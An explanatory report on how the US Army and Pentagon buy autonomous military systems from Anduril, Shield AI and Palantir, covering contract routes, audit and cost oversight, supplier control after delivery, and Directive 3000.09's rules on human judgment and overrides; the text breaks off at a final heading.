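# Government purchases of autonomous military systems from Anduril, Shield AI and Palantir, and the safety, audit and override requirements attached to them

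## The three companies and how governments buy from them

Autonomous military systems are vehicles, sensors and weapons in which software does part of the work of a pilot, an analyst or a gunner. The software may plan a route, pick out an object in a video feed or match a target to a weapon. Some systems can attack a target without further action by an operator. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has a separate directive for those systems.

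Three American companies, Anduril, Shield AI and Palantir, sell autonomous military systems, or the software inside them, to the Pentagon and allied governments. Software can change after the buyer has tested it, and it is hard to inspect from outside. Buyers therefore want evidence that a system is safe, a way to check what it did and what it cost, and a way for a person to stop it. The kind of contract they use partly determines how much of this they get.

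### What each company sells

Palmer Luckey, a virtual-reality entrepreneur, founded Anduril in 2017. According to *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026), the company focused from the start on security work such as anti-drone defence and border protection. It makes sensor towers, small surveillance drones, a jet called Fury and, for the Australian navy, a large uncrewed submarine. Its Lattice software connects them. At a military base, according to Janes, Lattice merges data from Anduril's sensors and other makers' equipment into one picture, alerts operators to intruders and presents options for dealing with them. An extension, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, lets one operator manage several vehicles, the Australian defence magazine EX2 reported when the extension launched. In November 2025 the US Army chose Lattice for counter-drone fire control, the step from tracking an object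 to aiming at it. The OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, classes that choice as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but none has been reported.

Sources disagree about how open Lattice is to other companies' products. Ferguson reports in *Anduril* that Luckey says more than 100 existing Pentagon systems are connected to it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists Lattice among the command programs that each solve the problem "only for its own drones". Openness matters because a buyer has less power to demand changes or records from a supplier it cannot replace.

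Shield AI, founded in 2015, sells a program called Hivemind, which it describes as an AI pilot. On the company's V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands on its tail, a conventional autopilot keeps the aircraft in the air and Hivemind connects to that autopilot, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Hivemind and V-BAT*. Hivemind supplies mission autonomy, which means it plans routes, manages the task and passes messages between aircraft. The company markets the V-BAT for finding and targeting threats where an enemy has jammed satellite navigation and radio, and for watching borders and seas, according to the release in ASDNews' *Shield AI Unveils V-BAT Block Upgrade Powered by Hivemind* (2025).

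Customers can have Shield AI's engineers build the pilot for them, or they can license the tools and build their own, as Honeywell Aerospace did. The two companies say Honeywell's team flew a small drone autonomously about six weeks after starting, and they estimate that this would have taken 54 weeks without the tools. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Honeywell flew two aircraft, one of which found and tracked a target using a model Honeywell had trained, then sent the other to drop a payload there. A government that buys such a product needs safety evidence from both suppliers, because tests of Hivemind's route planning don't measure how well Honeywell's model recognizes targets.

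Palantir is the oldest of the three companies and the least like an arms maker. It began in 2003 with software for American counter-terrorism analysts. Its main product, Foundry, combines an organisation's databases into one model of its people, equipment and activities, which staff can use to run analyses and issue instructions. Gotham, a related product, does similar work for intelligence and military operations, and a third product links large language models to both. In a weapon system, this software is used early in the decision process, where it affects what a commander sees and which actions the screen offers. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors for 2025, reports revenue of $4.5 billion, 54 per cent of it from governments. Revenue has since grown very fast, reaching $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3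 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

The annual report also describes audit logs, checkpoints for human review and a delivery system, Apollo, that can send out upgrades every day. The logs and checkpoints are useful if they work as described, but the filing includes no tests of them. Daily upgrades complicate testing because results apply only to the version tested.

### Three questions about one drone

Suppose a base commander buys a drone that intercepts other drones. Towers with radar and cameras detect something flying towards the fence. Software classifies the object and shows a guard the options. The guard approves one, and the interceptor takes off.

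To judge whether the system is safe, the commander needs assurance, meaning evidence from tests, analysis and records that it will behave as required. Here that would include figures for how often the software mistakes a bird or a hobbyist's aircraft for an attacker, and results from trials in bad weather and under jamming. One successful interception on a clear day provides very little of this evidence.

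To audit a system after a wrong interception, an investigator needs logs showing which sensor reported what, which label the guard saw, and how long the guard took to approve. Auditing the company is a separate job with different legal powers, in which auditors check whether each interceptor really cost what the government paid. A contract can provide for either kind of audit without the other.

An operator can override the system by refusing a shot, recalling an interceptor in flight or shutting the whole system down. All three take time, and the last two may need a working radio link. *Compliance by Design I* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes both Lattice and Hivemind as programs that propose actions while an operator authorises any lethal force. It adds that Hivemind's operator can intervene in real time. But Shield AI sells Hivemind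 for places where communications fail, so its limits have to be on board before take-off. The essay describes independent monitors that keep Hivemind within preset bounds, but this is an account of the design. The flight test it relies on showed an aircraft switching between the two programs in mid-air, and did not show that an operator under pressure can refuse a shot.

### The routes to a contract

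The slowest route is usually the ordinary contract, which follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook. A buying office publishes a formal request, companies answer it under set procedures, and the rules restrict conversation between the two sides in the meantime. One official told GAO, Congress's audit office, that proposals arrive three to six months after such a request on average (*Other Transaction Agreements*, 2025). In exchange, the government gets protective clauses by default, such as the right to end the contract at will, which the contractor generally lacks. Unless the product is commercial, larger contracts also require the company to follow cost accounting standards, and officials can more easily bring in the Pentagon's auditors.

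A commercial purchase follows the same rulebook with fewer requirements, on the theory that a market has already tested the price. Commercial buying has been the Pentagon's default since the defence act of December 2025, and an office must produce senior-level paperwork before it chooses a non-commercial supplier, according to War on the Rocks. One common form is the commercial solutions opening, a broad invitation for companies to offer what they have. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) notes that a company chosen in such an open contest can later receive a production contract without rival bids. The market theory fits Palantir fairly well, since its sales to American businesses overtook its sales to the US government in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (2026). It fits an armed interceptor much less well, because there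 are few private customers to test the price.

Other transaction agreements fall entirely outside the standard procurement rules. A specially trained official negotiates every term with the company, starting from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research, and later extended them to prototypes and production. Pentagon commitments under prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. A March 2025 memorandum made such agreements the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition track. Buyers can draft the description of the work with the company, and proposals tend to arrive within one or two months. But awards for the weapon projects GAO examined took from about one month to 16, and the Pentagon's own guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always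 quicker.

Several checks survive by law. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, as amended to December 2024, calls for competition as far as practicable. A prototype expected to cost more than $100 million needs written approval from the head of the buying organisation. One above $500 million needs a more senior signature and 30 days' notice to Congress. Any agreement that pays more than $5 million must also let GAO examine the company's records, but this right has gaps:

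- It does not apply to a company that has signed no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year.
- For a company whose only recent government agreements were of this flexible kind, GAO may see only the types of record that those agreements opened.
- The head of the buying organisation can waive it in the public interest, after notifying Congress and GAO.
- It lapses three years after the final payment.

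The default protection no longer applies. Some agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which could be a problem for a base that relies on the company's drones.

When a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may order production from the same company without a new competition, provided it held one for the original agreement. This can save considerable time. The order can take the form of another flexible agreement or an ordinary contract. If the expected cost exceeds $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that the route is essential to critical national security objectives and must tell the defence committees of Congress. The statute requires the prototype to have been "successfully completed", but it leaves that finding to the Pentagon and sets no testing standard, so success could mean a proven abort command or merely a working demonstration.

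Of the 18 weapon projects in GAO's sample, ten went back to ordinary contracts at this stage or planned to, with more development and testing first. Only two planned to use the shortcut. Officials said ordinary contracts gave them a clearer view of costs and a lower risk of overpaying, and Army leaders told some of them that their projects were too expensive for a flexible agreement. The sample is a weak guide to what will happen with Lattice or Hivemind, because it covers missile defence, long-range artillery and satellites, mostly under older arms companies, and the same officials thought commercial products were better suited to flexible production deals.

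Congress has since reduced the cost oversight that comes with an ordinary contract. Section 1826 of the December 2025 act exempts "nontraditional" contractors from supplying certified cost data and from the government's cost principles, whichever type of contract they hold. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a company qualifies if it has no contract under full cost accounting standards and has had none in the past year. Large companies can qualify, and GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional in its figures. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the act also raised the threshold for full standards from $50 million to $100 million, which makes the status easier to keep.

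A programme of record is a purchase with its own approved place in the defence budget, so its funding no longer depends on a commander's support for an experiment. Purchases made under any of these contracts can have this status. Maven, Palantir's targeting software, gained it in March 2026. The largest programmes also face formal reviews before they move from one phase to the next, and GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the costliest. Faster tracks for software and rapid prototypes have fewer reviews, and the December 2025 act raised the cost threshold for major programmes.

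Most of the checks in these purchasing routes concern money, competition and approval, and the audits they involve are of the company's accounts. Requirements that an interceptor be able to distinguish a bird from a bomb, or turn back when ordered, come from directives, military standards and terms that the buying office has to add to the contract.

### What the public can see

The announced value of an agreement may be a ceiling, which is the most the government can spend and is often far more than it has committed. The Army's 2026 agreement with Anduril has a ceiling of $20 billion, which the Army does not have to spend in full, and the first new order under it was for $87 million. The Army valued its agreement with Microsoft for soldiers' headsets at up to $21.9 billion, but it cut the plan back after technical trouble and had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

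Official announcements are the most common source, but they give few details. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) gives the price ($99.6 million) and length (11 months) of an agreement with Anduril's team, along with approving quotations from generals. It contains nothing on testing, logs or manual control. The price is just below the $100 million threshold for written approval, but that threshold counts all options for further work, and the announcement mentions none.

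Laws, directives, budget papers and some test reports are also public, and memos occasionally leak, but each gives only partial information. A budget paper shows what the Pentagon wants to pay for, and a directive sets out what an office should require, but the clauses that would connect the two seldom become public. Outsiders can at least look up the standard terms of an ordinary contract in the published rulebook, whereas a flexible agreement has no standard terms.

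Even the Pentagon's own records contain errors. GAO checked 48 production contracts that the department had reported to Congress as ordinary contracts following a prototype, and found that only seven fit that description. About half the money for prototype agreements goes through consortia, industry groups whose managers pass the work on to members. Of the 2,431 database records that GAO examined, 395 listed the consortium manager instead of the company doing the work.

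## The Army's enterprise contracts with Palantir and Anduril

Since July 2025 the US Army has moved its many separate purchases from Palantir and Anduril into one large contract with each company. Under these enterprise contracts, the Army negotiates terms and prices once, and offices then order from the list.

The Palantir agreement came first and merged 75 contracts. Palantir held 15 of them directly, and the U.S. Army (2025) described the other 60 as related. The agreement has a ceiling of $10 billion, and other parts of the Pentagon can order from it. According to Nextgov's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told reporters that purchases for the Army's intelligence data platform and for Vantage, another Army data system, would move to the agreement.

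The Army merged the contracts partly because it didn't always know what software it owned. In DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*, Danielle Moyer, executive director of Army Contracting Command, said a buyer can read the brand on a tank's wheels, but the Army may not see whose software is inside a weapon when the maker uses a software company as a subcontractor. She also said that with several contracts for one supplier, the Army could have bought the same thing twice at different prices.

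The Anduril contract followed on 13 March 2026, with a ceiling of $20 billion, and replaced more than 120 separate purchases (U.S. Army, 2026). Both contracts run for five years with an option for five more (Nextgov, *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement*). Offices across the federal government can use the Anduril contract to order hardware as well as software. Companies have long sold office software through contracts like these. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, conceded that the arrangement is more complicated for his company because its products range from software to drones and headsets (Defense One, *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program*, 2026).

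The Army awarded both contracts without competition. In a notice before the award, it argued that only Anduril could supply Anduril's entire suite of products with the necessary security approvals, and it used almost the same wording about Palantir. Defining the requirement as a company's own product line excluded every other supplier, even one with a better command program or a cheaper sensor tower than Anduril's. The Army's better argument is that the two companies had won earlier competitions for much of the work merged into these contracts.

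Spending remains far below the ceilings. An undated tally in Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS* puts commitments under the Palantir agreement at $414.1 million, about 4 per cent of the maximum. It lists 20 orders, the latest dated 30 December 2025. A $252.5 million order placed in November 2025 makes up about three-fifths of the total.

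### From a drone threat to an $87 million order

The first new order under the Anduril contract came from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, an Army-led group that the Pentagon set up in August 2025 to improve defences against small drones. *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) reported that people had flown unidentified drones over American territory hundreds of times in the past few years, including over sensitive bases. The Pentagon's inspector general found that unclear and inconsistent policies had left important bases exposed, according to an article from Air University. An Iranian drone killed six American troops in Kuwait on 1 March 2026.

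Bases already had radars, cameras, jammers and interceptors from many makers, but these often couldn't share information. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said that its testing, and then a visit to Ukraine, had convinced him of the need for one common command system. *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026), the task force's own account, includes his statement and calls Lattice "proven", but gives no test results or comparison with a rival.

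Around November 2025, when the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software for counter-drone fire control in a mobile command system called IBCS-M, the software went through a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Anduril said that it connected an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours and that the system shot down all four targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025). With so few targets, a system that hit only half the time would still hit all four in about one of every 16 such trials.

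Anduril announced the $87 million order on 16 March 2026, three days after the contract. The order made Lattice the common platform for any counter-drone system that agencies buy through the government's marketplace. Outsiders learn of such orders partly from Anduril, and Steckman promised to publicise only the major ones.

In May the Army placed a further one-year order, worth up to $4.8 million, to integrate Lattice and IBCS-M for the task force, according to HigherGov's database entry *W9128Z26DA001-W912CH26FA104* (2026). The same month, American and allied troops at an exercise in Lithuania tried more than 20 counter-drone systems and evaluated IBCS-M as the common screen for operators, according to Scher's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (2026). By September testers at Yuma were running Lattice themselves, and at least 20 companies had to feed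 their sensor and targeting data into it, according to Vincent's *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (2026).

The enterprise contract was the earliest of several points in this chain where a safety requirement could have been added. The Army could have required test evidence with every software release, logs in a readable format and a working stop command, and those terms would have covered every order. The Army's notice and press release deal with prices, data rights and open design, but mention none of these safety terms. The notice does cite "provisional authorizations", but these are security approvals for holding sensitive data and do not show how often Lattice mistakes a bird for a drone.

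Detailed requirements fit better in the order, whose description of the work could set a maximum false-alarm rate or state what an interceptor must do if it loses contact with the operator after launch. A buyer could also withhold part of the payment until soldiers had tried the manual controls under jamming.

A third opportunity came with the task force's test standards, which it issued three days before the Anduril contract. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026) reports that the task force at first released only a summary, in which it promised repeatable tests and common baseline criteria. The Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* announced the later publication of the full version. Testers first applied the standards in Lithuania, two months after the order, so the choice of Lattice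 did not depend on the standards.

The standards make results comparable, but the buyer decides whether a poor result blocks a purchase. According to *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), Ross said after the September trials that the task force would certainly buy some of the equipment and would decide in "days, not weeks". His staff use AI agents to sort the test data and rank products, and he acknowledged that the rankings are only as good as the data. Quick purchases reward companies that paid their own way to the trial, but they leave little time to investigate an odd result.

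The September trials also used Lattice as the baseline for measuring everyone else's products. This is a sensible way to find out whether a radar works with the system troops will have, but it is a weaker test of Lattice itself. If Lattice wrongly merged two drones into one, the error could look like a fault in the radar unless testers had also recorded the radar's raw output.

Updates are the last point at which requirements can be added, and they recur for as long as the contract runs. Parks Hughes, Anduril's managing director for air defence, promised a "continuously improving" product built on lessons from users around the world, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities*. An improvement to target recognition can change which objects the guard sees as threats, so the order would have to require new tests after each one.

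### Auditing the price

If the Army bought interceptors from Anduril in a large non-commercial purchase without competition, the company would have to disclose its costs and certify that the figures were accurate, complete and current. If Anduril had hidden a cheaper quotation for the motor, the government could claim back the difference. The defence act of December 2025 raised the threshold at which companies generally have to disclose and certify their costs from $2.5 million to $10 million.

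Cost accounting standards require a company to divide shared costs, such as rent and directors' salaries, consistently. This is meant to stop it from making government work look expensive by charging it too large a share. The standards now start to apply at $35 million, and the full set applies at $100 million.

Neither rule applies to a qualifying commercial purchase at a fixed price, however large. The federal contract data in HigherGov's entries for Anduril (*W9128Z26DA001*) and Palantir (*W519TC25D0039*, 2025) list both contracts as commercial and exempt from the accounting standards. The companies do not need the separate relief for "nontraditional" contractors here, because the products' commercial status is enough.

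A fixed price protects the Army from cost overruns, which Anduril must absorb (Fortune, 2026). But it doesn't show that the price was fair. If the $100,000 interceptor costs $40,000 to make, the Army still pays $100,000 and may never learn the production cost.

Officials must still determine that the price is reasonable before they buy. They can compare it with earlier sales and ask for sales records and other data that the company does not certify. Merging the contracts makes this easier because one office can now see what every buyer paid. Moyer, speaking of enterprise agreements in general, also raised the idea of clauses that would let the Army renegotiate its price if a supplier sold the same product for less elsewhere.

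The standard terms for larger commercial contracts still let GAO examine records directly connected with the contract until three years after the final payment. They don't require a company to create records it wouldn't otherwise keep, so GAO might find invoices but no breakdown of what an interceptor cost. The Pentagon's own contract auditors have less access than GAO because they lose the general right to inspect costs that they have under ordinary negotiated contracts. A contracting officer can still ask them to help assess a price.

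Other transaction agreements remove more oversight requirements. Contractors do not have to provide certified cost data or follow the cost accounting standards unless the two sides negotiate something similar, and GAO has narrower access to records. According to the Army's release, the Anduril contract absorbed "agreements" as well as contracts. If some of these were other transaction agreements, the consolidation may have improved GAO's access to records on later orders.

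### Control after delivery

A software supplier can keep some power over a product after selling it. It can forbid certain uses in its licence, refuse to renew access, or send an update that changes how the product behaves. In early 2026, licence restrictions on use led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its models also reached classified networks through Palantir's software. The company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved, but the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use.

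Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using the models in either way, but they objected in principle to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. They argued that law and military policy already set limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government may lawfully buy. He added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

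In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge in San Francisco suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The disagreement is largely about whether public rules are a sufficient limit. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and in June Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days, so a supplier that relied on the directive would depend on rules its customer controls. But a company decides its terms of use privately, and neither voters nor Congress can amend them.

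Trump's June order was part of the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It instructs them to use contract clauses "or other means" to deal with supplier control. Under the memorandum, no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is unclear about whether a company could also disable a system with approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* presents it that way, but the sentence can equally mean that no company should be able to disable a system even with approval.

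The word "capability" makes this demanding. A company that can send daily upgrades, as Palantir can through Apollo, can usually also break or withdraw a product, and a promise not to do so would leave that capability in place. To remove it, the government would have to hold its own copy of the software and approve each update before installation. This would also help with assurance, because the tested version would stay in use until an official accepted a new one.

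It could also delay the response to an emergency. If Anduril discovered a fault in Lattice that labeled medical helicopters as hostile drones, the company's fastest response would be to switch off the faulty function at every base. A workable clause would name an official who can approve that within minutes and would leave local operators free to stop the system themselves. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not assign that ability to the soldier at the screen, so the clauses have to assign it.

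Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. This requirement also covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a company whose model is used in Palantir's product. The agency may end a contract for default, which treats the company as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no breach. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

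The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and it expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The policy also covers reliability, testing and civil liberties, so on paper an agency could use the same power against a supplier that kept resisting tests. The privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to those protections (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

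On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. GAO works for Congress, and if its requests count as congressional ones, the order could slow GAO's audits, the main outside audits that a commercial contract still allows.

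### Lower prices and dependence on one supplier

The Army expects the contracts to save money in three ways. It gets discounts that grow with yearly spending, it no longer pays other companies fees to resell Palantir's or Anduril's products, and its staff avoid weeks of negotiation on each order. These savings are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, spoke of a "potential" for billions. The firmest number is a count of contracts. The Army said that 14 enterprise contracts had replaced 118 older ones, a cut of 88 per cent, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). That count is hard to reconcile with the Army's figures for Palantir and Anduril alone, which add up to more than 195.

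Leaving these contracts could become too expensive for the Army, even though the terms make it easy. Moyer said each enterprise agreement has a minimum purchase, and once the Army has met it, "you don't ever have to use that contract again". Garciga made a similar point about avoiding large upfront payments. Neither mentioned the cost of retraining operators or reconnecting every radar to another program.

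In its notices for both deals, the Army cited the companies' existing connections to hundreds of military systems as an advantage. Each new order adds connections, which deepens the Army's dependence and will strengthen the case for staying with the companies at the next review. The Army has promised to reassess both arrangements every 18 to 24 months, and a serious review would have to estimate the cost of switching.

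Data rights affect that cost because they determine what the government may do with a product's code, technical documents and interfaces, including whether it can show them to a rival company or an independent tester. The Army promises "consistent Army data rights and open system design" in its notices but doesn't give the terms. For commercial software, the government normally receives the same licence as other customers, which rarely includes the source code. The Pentagon's announcement describes Lattice as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture". In practice, other companies can connect to Lattice, but Anduril keeps control of the core software.

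This arrangement may increase competition among the makers of sensors and interceptors. Robert Fletcher, who leads the sensor team at Yuma, said the aim was for any counter-drone product to plug into the same system, so that a base could buy it, move it and use it. A small radar company then needs to build one connection instead of ten. A company that wants to replace Lattice does not benefit, because the other companies have built their products to work with Lattice.

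The Army says the Anduril contract "will not substitute for competition on any future programs", and it made the same promise about Palantir. Moyer explained that companies will still compete for a new programme, and if Palantir wins or supplies part of the winning product, the Army will use the agreement to get the discount. An Army spokesperson described orders under the Anduril contract in similar terms. The promise covers new programmes, but much of the money may go to extensions of old ones. The contract data list the May integration order as not competed on the ground that only Anduril could do the work, which was probably true once the task force had chosen Lattice.

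The White House made the same complaint in its June memorandum, accusing earlier administrations of creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and telling agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers. That requirement covers AI models, which are fairly easy to swap, and would be harder to apply to a command program that connects the sensors and weapons of an entire base.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command as a buyer

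Palantir and Anduril may soon have another large customer besides the Army. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy its own equipment. Normally the Army, Navy and Air Force buy equipment and train people, and the commands that run operations use what the services provide. Special Operations Command is an exception because it has its own power to buy.

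*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable in an internal memo of 30 November. The planning team must discuss the proposed acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December, and the command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. Delegation could let the command start buying sooner, but Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has.

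The command could order from Anduril's list without a new contract, since the agreement is open to the whole federal government. Combining the buyer and the user in one organisation should shorten the time between request and delivery. It could also give one office enough influence to demand the same logs, test reports and stop commands from every drone maker. But the people who want a system quickly would also decide how much testing it needs, unless Congress gives that decision to someone else.

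Congress must also approve the funding. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth is seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the command's start-up funds are to come from the same kind of bill, and that its passage is in doubt.

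## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Army's contracts with Palantir and Anduril leave most safety terms to the individual order. An official who writes an order for an armed system must follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current text, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers the role a weapon must leave to human judgment, the tests it must go through, and the cases that need approval from top officials.

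The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, said so when the update came out and called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

### Whom the directive binds

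The directive applies to organisations inside the Pentagon, such as the armed services, the commands that run operations and the defence agencies. Its rules apply to companies such as Anduril, Shield AI and Palantir only when an official turns them into a specification, a test or a contract clause.

Under the directive, a weapon's controls must give operators "transparent feedback on system status". An office buying interceptors has to turn this into a requirement that a supplier can be tested against, such as that the screen show a lost radio link within two seconds. If the office leaves that out, Anduril could deliver a screen that hides a lost link and still meet its contract. The office would have neglected Pentagon policy, but the Army would have no claim against the company. The directive does require the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the writing of "concrete,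 testable requirements", an acknowledgement that its own wording is too general to test against.

The directive does not apply to buyers outside the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch noted in a February 2023 review that the policy does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, or law enforcement and border control. Exports go through the existing procedures for technology security and foreign disclosure, so an allied government that buys an Anduril munition is not bound by the directive's rules.

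### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by technical sophistication. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed to let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track objects, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

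The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend, so one product can meet both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example. Connected through Lattice, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. If so, armed forces use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive's flow chart classifies such weapons by intended use, so the classification depends partly on software settings and standing orders that can change after delivery.

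The meaning of "specific target group" also matters, because an operator who selects a group authorises attacks on everything in it. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but the glossary rules out general classes of target and even a single model of tank or aircraft. It is clearer than the Pentagon's examples, which Just Security complained only hint at whether "any armored vehicle" would be too broad.

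The same article describes a harder case that the glossary doesn't resolve. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area and attack tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the operator's selection or making their own. A commander could avoid the problem by ordering the drones to request a new decision whenever a group breaks up, but that requires a radio link.

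The directive classes a missile that locks on to its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely only selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. This is reasonable for a missile that searches a small patch of sea for a few seconds, but less convincing for a munition that circles over a town for half an hour, since other vehicles can drive into view.

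### Human judgment and working controls

All these weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the word flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to control the weapon by hand or approve every shot.

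The argument for flexibility is strongest for defensive systems. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a dozen missiles, and requiring someone to approve each shot could lose the ship. In that case the crew exercises judgment earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the policy explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also regretted that the 2023 text dropped several references to "control", a word that covers the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the thinking behind it. A Pentagon official replied at a briefing that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner".

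Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an unnamed official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In ordinary military usage, that means a person selects the targets. The directive does not require this, and it has an approval process for weapons that select targets themselves. The official may have described actual practice correctly, but a buyer could not rely on the directive to enforce it.

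The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand. It must make clear which actions are theirs and which are the system's, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must also give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone running Shield AI's Hivemind can't get that input if its radio link is jammed, so it would have to detect on its own that it had reached a time or area limit and end the attack.

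These rules set no time limit for an override, so a clear shutdown procedure could still take longer than the attack it is meant to stop. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter. The operator must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A supplier that wants its interceptor classed as operator-supervised therefore has to show what happens when the communications link drops.

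The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents.
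- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the Pentagon can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The directive's main provisions for auditing a system's behaviour are its "traceable" requirement and a rule that relevant personnel be able to audit the system's technologies and data sources. Neither states which events a weapon must log or how long the records must be kept. An investigator trying to learn what label a guard saw before a mistaken interception would depend on the logging and retention requirements set by the office that bought the system.

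### Four products and the flow chart

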